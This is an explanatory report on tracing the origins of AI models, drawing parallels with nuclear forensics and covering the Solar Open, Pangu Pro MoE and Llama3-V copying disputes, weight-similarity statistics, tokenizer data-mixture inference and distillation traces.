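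A model's architecture is its closest counterpart to physical dimensions, and anyone with the model's files can easily read it. Solar Open 100B, a language model from the South Korean company Upstage, has 48 layers, and a list of 4,096 numbers passes through them. Each layer has 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, 8 of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. In the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage writes that it kept this arrangement close to the "proven designs" of two earlier models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It tested variations using a prototype with 10 billion weights, and it departed from GLM-4.5 in places, for example by using experts in every layer instead of starting with a few ordinary layers.

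Developers often borrow designs like this and usually say so. Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes one new model as partly based on DeepSeek V4 and notes that Upstage's next model, Solar Open 2, uses a form of attention called Kimi Delta Attention. Borrowing is also practical. Just as a fuel pellet has to fit its tube, a model has to work with the software that runs it, and that software already exists for popular designs.

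A matching architecture is weak evidence of copying. RBMK-1500 fuel can be traced to one power station because no other station used it, but seven of the models in Thakur and Khoury's tests shared Llama-2-7B's architecture and had unrelated weights. A mismatch is more useful evidence, because ordinary fine-tuning and quantization don't change the layer count or width. It doesn't rule out copying, though, since a developer can delete layers or turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. A later part of this report covers an accusation of this kind.

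### The accusation against Solar Open 100B

Upstage built Solar Open for a South Korean government project to create independent national AI models. Five teams were competing, and the rules required each to train its model from scratch. On 1 January 2026, days before the first evaluation, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI (some English-language reports spell it Psionic), claimed on LinkedIn that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller version of GLM-4.5.

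His evidence came from LayerNorm, a small component that keeps the numbers inside a model at a steady scale. It divides a list of numbers by the list's overall size, then multiplies each entry by a weight learned in training. A layer usually has two LayerNorms, and in Solar Open each has 4,096 weights, one per entry. Ko used cosine similarity to compare these lists of weights between the two models. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports a similarity of 96.8 percent in certain sections, while Sionic AI's own later summary reports 0.99.

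Upstage answered the next day in a public session in Seoul, which it also streamed on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints. He said that training from scratch allows borrowing ideas from another model's architecture but not using its trained weights.

Kim also pointed out that the disputed weights made up only about 0.0004 percent of the model. This is correct, since 48 layers with two lists of 4,096 weights each come to 393,216 out of 102.6 billion. He then said that the other 99.9996 percent of Solar Open was completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because Ko had compared only a tiny part of the model and had no evidence either way about the rest.

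Ko had also questioned the tokenizer. Kim said the two vocabularies shared about 80,000 entries, or 41 percent of Solar's 196,000. The same overlap is 53 percent of the other model's 150,000 entries. Both figures are below the 70 percent that Kim said tokenizers of one family usually exceed.

The training record was the strongest part of Upstage's case. A series of checkpoints shows outsiders how the weights developed, and it would have been hard to fabricate overnight. Asia Business Daily reports that Upstage disclosed the entire training record, while Digital Today reports that it disclosed key development data. Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at the Korean internet company Kakao, also concluded that Solar Open did not derive from GLM-4.5-Air.

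On 3 January, two days after his first post, Ko Seok-hyun apologised to Kim and others whom his sudden allegation had taken aback. He said he had thought it right to raise a matter of national interest quickly, before doing further checks. The science minister, Baek Kyung-hoon, praised both men and said the debate had shown him a bright future for Korean AI.

### Why unrelated models scored 0.99

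LayerNorm weights typically start at 1, and in many models they stay positive and similar in value throughout training. Two lists of weights like this point in roughly the same direction, even if the models were trained independently.

Take two unrelated lists of n weights, each with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, meaning that a typical weight lies about 0.1 from the average. To get the cosine, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows. Because the deviations in one list have nothing to do with those in the other, they cancel out, and the average product is close to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The squared length of each arrow is about n × (0.5² + 0.1²), or 0.26n. The cosine is therefore

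0.25n / 0.26n ≈ 0.96

although the lists have nothing in common except their average. The general formula, for two lists with the same average μ, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r, is

cosine = (μ² + rσ²) / (μ² + σ²)

Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each list's average, so it measures whether the two lists go up and down in the same places. In the example, the correlation r runs from 0 for unrelated lists to 1 for identical ones, but the cosine only moves from 0.96 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.05, unrelated lists would have a cosine of 0.99.

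Sionic AI later published this correction itself in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which recomputed the similarity after removing the averages and found a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air. For calibration, the re-analysis also compared two other models with GLM-4.5-Air. The correlation was about 1.0 for INTELLECT-3, which descends from GLM-4.5-Air, and about 0.02 for Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model. With 4,096 weights, chance alone typically produces correlations of around 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the results for Solar Open and Phi are what one would expect from models with no connection to GLM-4.5-Air.

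Sionic AI adds, correctly, that a score of 0.99 can't be interpreted without knowing how other pairs of models score, and that LayerNorm alone can't show whether one model derives from another. A correlation of 0.01 removes Ko's evidence and makes ordinary fine-tuning very unlikely, since fine-tuning left INTELLECT-3's LayerNorm weights almost unchanged. But someone trying to hide a copy could reset or rescale a few hundred thousand LayerNorm weights far more easily than billions of others. The re-analysis can't address that possibility, but Upstage's training records do.

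Thakur and Khoury used the same remedy when they subtracted the diagonal that all trained residual networks share.

### A component that really was shared

Another of the five teams was Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company. In early January 2026 the Korean press reported that its HyperCLOVA X model used a vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers a language model can process, with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The similarity was real, and Naver acknowledged that it had adopted an outside encoder. By June 2026 the company had its own encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, which it presented in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

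The case also complicates the question of origin, because a model can be partly its developer's own work. A vision encoder is a separate block of weights that a developer attaches to a language model. Copied weights in the encoder do not show who trained the language model, just as a fuel rod's metal tube and the pellets inside it can have different makers. An examiner therefore has to compare models component by component and report which components match.

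### The accusation against Pangu Pro MoE

A similar accusation half a year before the Solar dispute ended with much less agreement. On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights that it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Huawei's report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes a design that sorts the experts into groups to spread the work evenly over many chips. On 4 July a group using the name HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Qwen-2.5 14B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. Upcycling means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by reusing its weights, then training it further.

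*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using the four matrices that control attention, labelled Q, K, V and O. It leaves out LayerNorm weights because, according to a footnote, they are easy to manipulate. For each matrix, the method calculates the standard deviation of the weights in every layer. This gives four curves per model, each with one value per layer, running from the first layer to the last. If two models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter curves to match the longer ones. It then computes the correlation between corresponding curves.

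The correlations between Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. Yoon and colleagues also looked at models with a documented ancestry, including Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had upcycled from a small ordinary Qwen model. Qwen1.5-MoE's curves still resembled those of its parent.

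This work is more careful than Ko's first post. It compares several unrelated pairs, and correlation already removes the averages. But the method reduces each matrix, with its millions of weights, to a single number, and the resulting curves are short and often smooth. Smooth curves correlate easily. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98 because both rise. If the weights of many models spread out in a similar way from the lower layers to the upper ones, their curves will correlate strongly even when nobody has copied anything.

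Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*. Reuters could neither contact HonestAGI nor find out who was behind it, and Alibaba did not immediately comment. The GitHub page soon disappeared, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that an archived copy survived. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the poster claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

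The critics also pointed out that Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei acknowledged that some basic components drew on other models' open-source code, and said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Similarly, Upstage used parts of a codebase from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and later corrected its licence notice. In both cases the notice is good evidence that the developer reused the code that runs the model, but the weights are a separate file, and a developer can run entirely new weights with borrowed code.

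ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, lists a report that a former Huawei employee also accused the company of reusing elements of Qwen. This testimony belongs to attribution more than to forensics, and it would need corroboration from records or other witnesses. Huawei's statement, as Reuters and Zhang report it, did not include training logs or early checkpoints like those Upstage later showed.

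### What unrelated models score on the same test

A year later other researchers tried the standard-deviation method on a larger set of models. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, scored 27 pairs that different organisations had trained independently, 10 pairs from one series, such as the smaller and larger versions of Llama 2, and 20 pairs in which one model was a fine-tuned descendant of the other. They did not test Pangu, but its score can be set against theirs:

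| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently trained | 27 | 0.482 | 0.956 |
| Same series, different size | 10 | 0.566 | 0.986 |
| Fine-tuned from the same base | 20 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B | 1 | 0.927 | 0.927 |

Five of the 27 independent pairs scored higher than 0.927. The highest score, 0.956, was for Meta's Llama-2-7B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights. The method had an AUROC of 0.655 for distinguishing independent pairs from pairs in one series, not far above guessing. It identified every fine-tuned descendant, but so did the three other weight comparisons in the study.

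The range that Yoon and colleagues gave for ordinary pairs, 0.3 to 0.7, was therefore too low for other models. Their list was weighted toward Qwen and Llama models of many sizes. Chen and colleagues compared mostly models of about 7 billion weights from seven families, and high scores were common among them. Chen and colleagues' 27 pairs come from only eight models, and one unusual model affects seven pairs, so five in 27 is a rough estimate of how often false matches occur.

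We can still estimate how strongly the Pangu score supports copying. All 20 fine-tuned descendants scored at least 0.927, as did 5 of the 27 independent pairs, or 19 percent. A score that high is therefore about five times as common among descendants as among unrelated models. If an investigator had put the odds against copying at 20 to 1 based on other evidence, the score would reduce them to about 4 to 1, which is a reason to investigate further but far from proof. This estimate overstates the evidence for copying because it treats every score above 0.927 alike, although no known descendant scored anywhere near as low as Pangu.

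The score doesn't rule out copying by Huawei either. None of the 20 descendants had gone through anything like the alleged upcycling. That process would have involved a new architecture and trillions of further training tokens, altering the weights far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. CodeLlama, after 500 billion extra tokens, had already lost most of its resemblance to Llama 2 on Thakur and Khoury's measure. Either a heavily retrained copy or an unrelated model might well score 0.927.

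A direct comparison of the weights would separate these possibilities better. Chen and colleagues also ran an older method called AWM, which matches up the layers of two models and compares their attention matrices directly. Every independent pair scored below 0.01 and every fine-tuned descendant scored above 0.99. The two sizes of Llama 2, which reached 0.984 on the standard-deviation test, scored 0.012 with AWM.

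In the same-series group, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, an ordinary model and a mixture of experts from the French company Mistral, scored 0.67 on AWM, while no other pair reached 0.09. This suggests that Mixtral contains weights from the smaller model and that a direct comparison can still detect upcycling. Outsiders could have run the same test on Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B, since both had public weights, but Yoon and colleagues reported only comparisons of the weights' statistical distributions.

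### Narrowing down by exclusion

Nuclear analysts usually start with a list of places the material could have come from and try to shorten it. They first take cheap measurements that don't damage the sample, such as a pellet's size, mass and approximate uranium-235 content. They then rule out every plant whose known products don't match those measurements, allowing for error in both. Next they measure whatever differs most among the remaining plants. If two plants press pellets to the same drawing, measuring more dimensions won't separate them, but trace impurities or the texture of the pellet's surface may.

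The process can leave one candidate, several or none. If none remains, the material came from somewhere not on the list, or someone has mixed or altered it. If one remains, the analysts can say that the sample is consistent with that plant. The strength of this evidence depends on how complete the list was, because if the true source was missing from it, the remaining plant may be the wrong one.

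One solid mismatch can be enough to exclude a source, while a match always leaves open how many other sources would also match. But exclusion only works with properties that later processing doesn't change. Australia had no enrichment plant, which ruled out an Australian factory as the source of the depleted uranium in Victoria, whatever had happened to the powder since. A pellet's diameter can exclude a reactor type only if nobody has ground down or crushed the pellet.

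An examiner can work in the same order with models, starting with the architecture and tokenizer, which are easy to read, and setting aside candidates that would have needed major changes to become the suspect model. The next step is to compare the weights directly, and a result like the 0.01 for Solar Open rules out ordinary fine-tuning. Slower work, such as asking developers for training records, is justified only for the candidates that remain. The examiner should not discard the candidates set aside in the first step, because a developer may have changed the architecture. Pangu's architecture is quite different from Qwen's, but HonestAGI suspected that Huawei had upcycled Qwen and changed its architecture.

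### Reference libraries for models

Exclusion requires a collection of reference samples, and models are much easier to collect than nuclear material. Plutonium samples are dangerous and tightly controlled, and their makers may regard their composition as secret, whereas a library of open-weight models can hold exact copies that anyone can check. The main limitation, as in Thakur and Khoury's tests, is that there are few independently trained models of a given size and design, and these are needed to establish how high unrelated models can score.

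Cisco's Model Provenance Kit (2026) is one of the first commercial tools of this kind. Its results depend on the models and thresholds that Cisco, a security vendor, has chosen, so a court or regulator would want an independent test of how often it falsely matches models outside Cisco's collection.

A larger library also produces more coincidental matches. The standard-deviation test wrongly matched 19 percent of unrelated pairs at a threshold of 0.927. At that rate, an examiner who compares a model with eleven unrelated ones has roughly a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent. With a false-match rate of one in a million, only about one in a hundred searches through 10,000 models would produce a false match. A large library therefore needs a stricter test than a single comparison does, and its users should report how many models they searched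 as well as the one that matched.

No public library includes the most capable closed models, because their developers keep the weights private. States have the same problem with nuclear material, and one solution is the national library. Each state keeps its own records and answers questions about whether a sample is consistent with its material, without sharing the data. AI companies could do something similar by comparing a suspect's weights with their own and reporting the result. Outsiders would have to trust the company's answer, so a neutral examiner might need to watch the comparison or repeat it under the company's supervision.

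## Does training data leave traces as ore leaves impurities in uranium?

Comparing weights doesn't help if the suspected parent is secret, or if a developer trained a model from scratch on data it had no right to use. An examiner must then look for traces of the training data in the model. Nuclear analysts face a similar problem with natural uranium, whose isotopes don't show which mine it came from, so they examine the small amounts of other elements in it.

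### Impurities from the ore and from the plant

Uranium ore is mostly ordinary rock. Some South African gold ore that is also processed for uranium contains only 0.04 to 0.05 percent uranium oxide. A mill grinds the ore and dissolves the uranium, usually with acid. It then separates the uranium from most of the other dissolved elements and precipitates it as a powder. This powder is called uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, although it can also be green, brown or black.

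Some impurities in uranium come from the ore. Others come from the processing plant, where chemicals add sodium, sulphate or magnesium and corroding steel vessels add iron and chromium. An impurity is evidence about the mine or the plant depending on its source, but the same element can come from either.

Marks, Borg and colleagues (2015), in *Technical Report on the Behavior of Trace Elements, Stable Isotopes*, followed impurities from ore to concentrate at sites in Texas, Canada and South Africa. At the South African site, the plant removed the ore's own lead, and lead from its chemicals and equipment replaced it. Uranium-238 decays into lead-206, so old uranium ore is rich in that isotope. The South African ore had about 190 atoms of lead-206 for every atom of lead-204, which no radioactive decay produces. The final powder had about 20, close to the figure for ordinary lead.

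### Why rare earths keep their proportions

Analysts put more trust in the rare earth elements, the metals from lanthanum to lutetium in the periodic table. When these metals react, their atoms nearly always lose three electrons, so acids and solvents dissolve them in much the same way. A mill that removes 99 percent of one removes roughly 99 percent of the next. Milling therefore sharply reduces the amounts but roughly preserves the proportions, which depend on how the ore formed.

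To plot these proportions as a curve, analysts first divide each element's concentration by its concentration in a class of primitive meteorites. This removes a zigzag that appears in every sample because elements with even atomic numbers are more common throughout the solar system than the odd-numbered elements beside them. Many curves dip at europium, which can lose two electrons instead of the usual three and then ends up in different minerals from its neighbours.

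In *Origin assessment of uranium ore concentrates*, Varga, Wallenius and Mayer (2010) found that milling did not change the impurity pattern. They added that in several cases the pattern was distinctive enough to suggest an origin without a comparison sample. That would make it partly a predictive signature, whereas Mayer and Glaser class impurity patterns as comparative.

The later measurements by Marks and colleagues support the more cautious view. The ore in Texas contained about 125 times as much lanthanum, the lightest rare earth, as lutetium, the heaviest. The concentrate contained only about 4 times as much and had lost the europium dip. At the Canadian site the ratio fell less, from 58 to 17, and the dip survived. The Texas plant used ion exchange, in which uranium sticks to a resin and is then washed off, and the Canadian plant did not. Marks and colleagues suspect that the resin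 releases the light and heavy rare earths unevenly. They recommend comparing concentrates with each other, because a concentrate may not match its ore.

### The jar labelled "Gamma Source"

In early 2009, Australian police raided a drug laboratory in the suburbs of a major city and found a small glass jar of radioactive green powder labelled "Gamma Source". The isotopes were less help than in the separate case of the depleted uranium in Victoria, because the powder was natural uranium.

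Keegan, Kristo and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Nuclear forensic analysis of an unknown uranium ore concentrate sample* that the sample most likely came from Mary Kathleen, a closed uranium mine in Queensland. Its unusual ratio of strontium-87 to strontium-86 matched that of a known sample from the mine. Three lead ratios also matched, and differed from those of a range of other Australian and foreign concentrates. Its rare earth pattern closely resembled those of both concentrate and ore from Mary Kathleen. A statistical comparison with a database of concentrates from mines around the world supported the conclusion.

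Other evidence was consistent with this. In their 2015 review, Keegan and colleagues report that the balance of sulphate and chloride in the powder strongly suggested it came from a mill that leached its ore with sulphate. The jar had once held Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, and was of a type used between 1956 and 1991.

Two signatures did not fit the others. Under an electron microscope, the particles in the jar differed from those in the Mary Kathleen sample in size, shape and surface texture. The powder's thorium-230 gave a purification date of 17 January 1964, plus or minus 233 days. The mine was operating during part of that range, so the date was possible, but the investigators thought it was too early. The impurities pointed to a later period, when the mill had switched from magnesia to ammonia to precipitate its uranium.

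Leftover thorium could explain the date. Suppose the mill made the powder in 1980. By 2009 it would have accumulated 29 years' worth of thorium. If the mill had also failed to remove 16 years' worth, the powder would appear to be 45 years old, which gives a date of 1964. Concentrates are impure, and their dates are less reliable than those of finished fuel.

An examiner who explains away whichever signature disagrees can confirm any suspicion. Here the reason for doubting the date applies to concentrates in general, and the investigators did not invent it for this jar. The particles are harder to dismiss. A mill can produce different textures from the same ore, but nobody showed that Mary Kathleen had made particles like these, so "most likely" is a fair description of the result.

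A similar analysis gave a vaguer answer for nearly 3 kilograms of wet, brownish-yellow powder found in 2003 in a shipment of scrap metal in Rotterdam harbour. Its uranium isotopes were natural, but it lacked the radium and polonium that build up in unprocessed ore, so someone had already processed it. It also contained more than 0.1 percent each of nine elements, including aluminium, iron, molybdenum and phosphorus. A European Commission laboratory in Germany used these elements, the rare earths and the isotopes of uranium, strontium and lead to judge that the powder probably came from the Middle East. Recycling Today's *Uranium oxide discovered by European scrap company* reports that, according to the scrap company's spokesman, the shipment came through a dealer in Jordan who was sure it was from Iraq. The laboratory's finding is consistent with this but can't confirm the country.

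### How a tokenizer records its text

A language model's closest counterpart to an ore impurity may be its tokenizer, since developers build one from a sample of text that often resembles the model's training data. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which splits the text into single bytes, roughly one per English letter, and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs. It joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, such as "th", then recounts and joins the next, which might be "th" and "e". It repeats this tens of thousands of times, and the tokenizer file lists every merge in order.

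Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that the order of a tokenizer's merges constrains the mix of text the developer used to train it. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. No other pair was more common at that point, so the text must have included a lot of computer code.

Suppose the text was a mixture of English and code, and that one pair occurs 30 times per thousand in English and 2 times per thousand in code. Another pair occurs once per thousand in English and 20 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the first pair earlier, that pair was at least as common in the mixture. Writing α for the share of English,

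30α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 1α + 20(1 − α)

This simplifies to 47α ≥ 18, so English made up at least 38 percent of the text. Other merges set upper limits. If a pair with frequencies of 5 in English and 22 in code was merged before one with frequencies of 12 and 3, the same calculation puts English at no more than 73 percent. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each merged pair was at least as frequent as any other available at the time, so the possible range becomes very narrow.

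With more categories, the general condition for each merge m and every rival pair p is

Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

where αᵢ is the share of category i and cᵢ is the pair's frequency in that category, counted after all the earlier merges. An examiner doesn't have the developer's actual text, only samples of the same kinds of text, so some inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore let each one fail by some amount and look for the shares that make the total failure as small as possible.

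They tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. With ten languages, the estimated shares were typically wrong by about 0.015 percentage points. With five kinds of mostly English text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), which share much of their vocabulary, the typical error was a little over 1 point, compared with about 20 for random guessing. The method was less accurate when the sample text differed from the text used to build the tokenizer. Using Wikipedia articles to analyse tokenizers built from web pages increased the error for ten languages about a hundredfold, to nearly 2 points.

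Analysts can read this signature without a library of other models, using samples of English, code and other kinds of text that anyone can collect. The method also works on some closed models, because companies often publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer of Anthropic's early Claude models was trained on text that was 57.5 percent code, when the company had published very little about its data. Like a rare earth pattern, which can point to a type of deposit, the result indicates types of text, not particular documents.

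### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Developers' own statements provide a partial check on the method for some commercial tokenizers. Meta reported that the Wikipedia text for its first LLaMA model covered 20 languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script. The method found mainly those languages and code, and no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. For GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, it estimated 99 percent English.

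The estimates for books are less convincing. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 7 to 26 percent of the training data for each tokenizer they studied. The estimate for LLaMA was 23 percent, although books made up only 4.5 percent of the model's reported training data. They suggest that developers may favour books when building tokenizers because books use more standard vocabulary than web pages. An error in the method could produce the same pattern, for instance if the sample books consistently differed from the developers' text.

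Developers also reuse tokenizers, as Instella's did with DeepSeek's. The estimates in this table come from Hayase and colleagues, as does the information on reuse:

| Tokenizer | Estimated source text | Later models that use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English | GPT-3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code | GPT-4; Llama 3, with additions |
| LLaMA | 23% books; no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi | Llama 2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 44% web pages, 26% books, 15% code | Pythia, OLMo, DCLM |

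Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by taking all 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and adding 27,744 of its own. An examiner who analysed the whole list would mostly learn about text that OpenAI had chosen. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the added merges and found they came mostly from text in languages other than English (48.5 percent) and code (30.2 percent).

A reused tokenizer resembles an impurity from a purchased chemical. It can be evidence of the supplier, but it provides little information about the ore. The tokenizers of Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 match exactly over 100,000 ordered steps. That can't be a coincidence, but it shows only that Meta used a file OpenAI had made public. Meta trained Llama 3's weights itself.

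### Vocabulary entries that training hardly touched

A mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model can leave marks in the weights. A string that appears often in the tokenizer's text gets its own vocabulary entry. If the developer then filters that string out of the training data, the entry almost never appears there, and the weights attached to it get very little useful training. Prompts containing such an entry, often called a glitch token, can make the model behave strangely. A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own entry in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

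An examiner with white-box access can look for these entries by the size of their weights. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen discarded entries whose output weights were more than five times larger or smaller than the vocabulary's median. The filter removed nothing from most of their models, and the most it removed was 1.6 percent of the vocabulary, in Qwen3-14B. The test is crude because an entry can have weights of normal size and still be barely trained.

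Glitch tokens could in principle show what text a developer collected and then discarded, which few other signatures can do. But if the developer borrowed the tokenizer, these tokens reflect differences between two companies' text, so an examiner needs to know where the tokenizer came from before drawing any conclusion.

### Rare text as evidence

Most documents leave no trace in a model that an examiner can reliably detect. A survey cited by Hayase and colleagues found that many tests for whether a model was trained on a particular document did little better than chance when the developer had removed duplicates from the training data. Material that hardly anyone else has is more useful, just as the unusual strontium ratio was in the Mary Kathleen case.

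In late May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Other developers soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, and that the two models' code differed mainly in variable names. The Chinese team had trained their model to read characters on the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of texts more than 2,000 years old, using unpublished images that they had scanned and labelled themselves. When they tested Llama3-V, it could read the characters too, and it made the same mistakes. The two students apologised, and their team withdrew the model.

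Llama3-V's developers couldn't have taught it this ability from public data, so they must have obtained either the private images or the model trained on them. The shared mistakes make it more likely that they obtained the model, because two systems trained separately on the same images would probably learn many of the same characters but get different ones wrong. The similar code was weaker evidence by itself, as in the Solar and Pangu disputes.

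This kind of evidence depends on luck, unlike a mark planted on purpose. The owner must have unusual data, remember that it's there, and think to test for it.

### The order in which a model saw its data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Memorization* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) describes a trace that doesn't depend on having rare data. Language models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training, much as a palimpsest, a manuscript page scraped and written over, shows its older writing only faintly. The difference is far too small to see in one passage, but it can show up across a large number of passages.

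Developers usually shuffle their training data into a random order. The test measures the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to passages from the original model's training data, and checks whether they rise with the passages' position in that order. Training a model separately on the same documents would not be expected to produce this trend. The random shuffle therefore lets the examiner calculate the probability of a false match without a collection of unrelated models for comparison.

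Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training records. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was about one in a hundred million or less. They also developed a version that uses only text written by the suspect model. It repeats the last part of the original model's training several times on reshuffled data and checks which copy fits the text best. This version can work with a few hundred tokens.

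The test can distinguish whether a model was derived from another or only shares training data with it, which most tests of outputs cannot do. Its main limitation is that only someone who has the original training order can run it. For most models that is the developer, who is also likely to be the accuser, so an outside examiner would want proof that the developer recorded the order before the dispute began.

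### Models that share data but not weights

For most pairs of models, nobody has a training order to check, so an examiner has to judge how similar their answers are. Wu, Zhao and Chen measured how much of that similarity comes from shared data. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 short prompts on subjects such as geography, history and code, with no chat formatting, and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens. For each prompt, they divided the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 with 10 tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The researchers averaged these scores over all the prompts and subtracted the overlap that the same two models showed on mismatched prompts, which comes from common words.

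These are the results for four kinds of pair:

| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer, successive generations | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models trained on the same data but sharing no weights were at least as similar as parent and child. This result comes from only three pairs, all from the Pythia family, whose members also share a tokenizer and a training method. *TokenPrint* therefore includes models from outside the family that other teams trained on the same public text collection, the Pile. On the final outputs after subtraction, the Pythia models scored 0.43 with one another. RWKV models, which have a very different architecture, also scored 0.43 with Pythia. Models from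 the chip company Cerebras, which have a different tokenizer and training method, scored 0.35, and pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

The resemblance also appeared early. After 0.7 percent of training, two Pythia models of different sizes already had an overlap of 0.25 after subtraction, although the correct answer was among the 20 most likely tokens for only 2 percent of the factual prompts. The similarity therefore can't come only from both having learned the right answers. The order of the data made no measurable difference. Models trained in the same order scored 0.463, and models trained in different orders scored 0.462. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues can detect order because it looks up particular training passages, while these prompts sample general habits.

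This is good evidence that training data leaves a recognisable pattern, but it makes copying harder to prove. At its best, the method separated models of one lineage from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.90, and the ranges for different relationships overlapped. GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, which come from different companies but have overlapping training data, scored 0.40 before subtraction, slightly more than the average fine-tuned model and its base. Two distant mines rarely produce ore with the same mix of impurities, but unrelated developers train language models on the same public web pages, encyclopedias and code.

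### Does a student show who taught it?

A distilled model is trained on its teacher's outputs, so it might carry traces of the teacher. DeepSeek's R1 distillations are a convenient test because their history is public. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on text generated by its own R1, so each distilled model got its starting weights from one model and its fine-tuning data from another.

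The base is much easier to find. Wu, Zhao and Chen ranked 33 candidates by overlap for five of these models. The true base came first once and second four times, behind a close relative such as a chat version made from the same base. When they removed the true base from the list, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. A top-ranked candidate may therefore be only a relative of the true base, and a close second place is a reason for caution.

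Their search for the teacher was less successful. They sampled answers from DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1, through its public service, and measured how often the top answers of 13 other models matched V3's. The four models distilled from R1 matched on 77 to 85 percent of prompts. But two Qwen3 models matched on 86 percent, InternLM on 85 and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model on 83. A threshold low enough to catch all four distilled models would also flag these four, out of nine models not distilled from R1. Their published figures give an AUROC of about 0.64, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

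One comparison hints that distillation leaves a trace. The R1 distillation built on Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79 percent of prompts, against 69 percent for Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B chat model. Both models began from the same weights, so the 10-point difference must come from their later training, and distillation is the obvious explanation. But this is only one pair of models, and an examiner could compare them only because DeepSeek had named the base model. If a developer trained a student from fresh weights and said nothing, an examiner would have no undistilled version to compare it with.

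Qwen3 and InternLM could score high because Chinese laboratories probably train on much of the same Chinese text, or because their developers used DeepSeek's outputs without disclosing it. Agreement with the teacher can't distinguish these explanations or show which model influenced the other.

A model's own account of its identity is no more reliable. Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it often called itself ChatGPT, and people suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on answers from OpenAI's models. But by then the web contained many passages in which ChatGPT introduces itself, and a model trained on ordinary web pages can learn to do the same. To use such a slip as evidence, an examiner would need to know how often it occurs in models whose developers never used ChatGPT's outputs. It is hard to find a recent model trained on web text for which anyone could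 guarantee that no such outputs were used.

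## Does the training recipe leave marks as processing shapes particles?

Two mills can start from similar ore, and two developers can train on much the same web pages, so an examiner would also want to know how the material or model was made. The size, shape and texture of uranium and plutonium particles, which specialists call morphology, reflect part of the processing method and can be seen under an electron microscope. A model's counterpart to processing is its training recipe, and researchers have begun to look for marks of the recipe in the weights.

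### How a plant shapes powder and pellets

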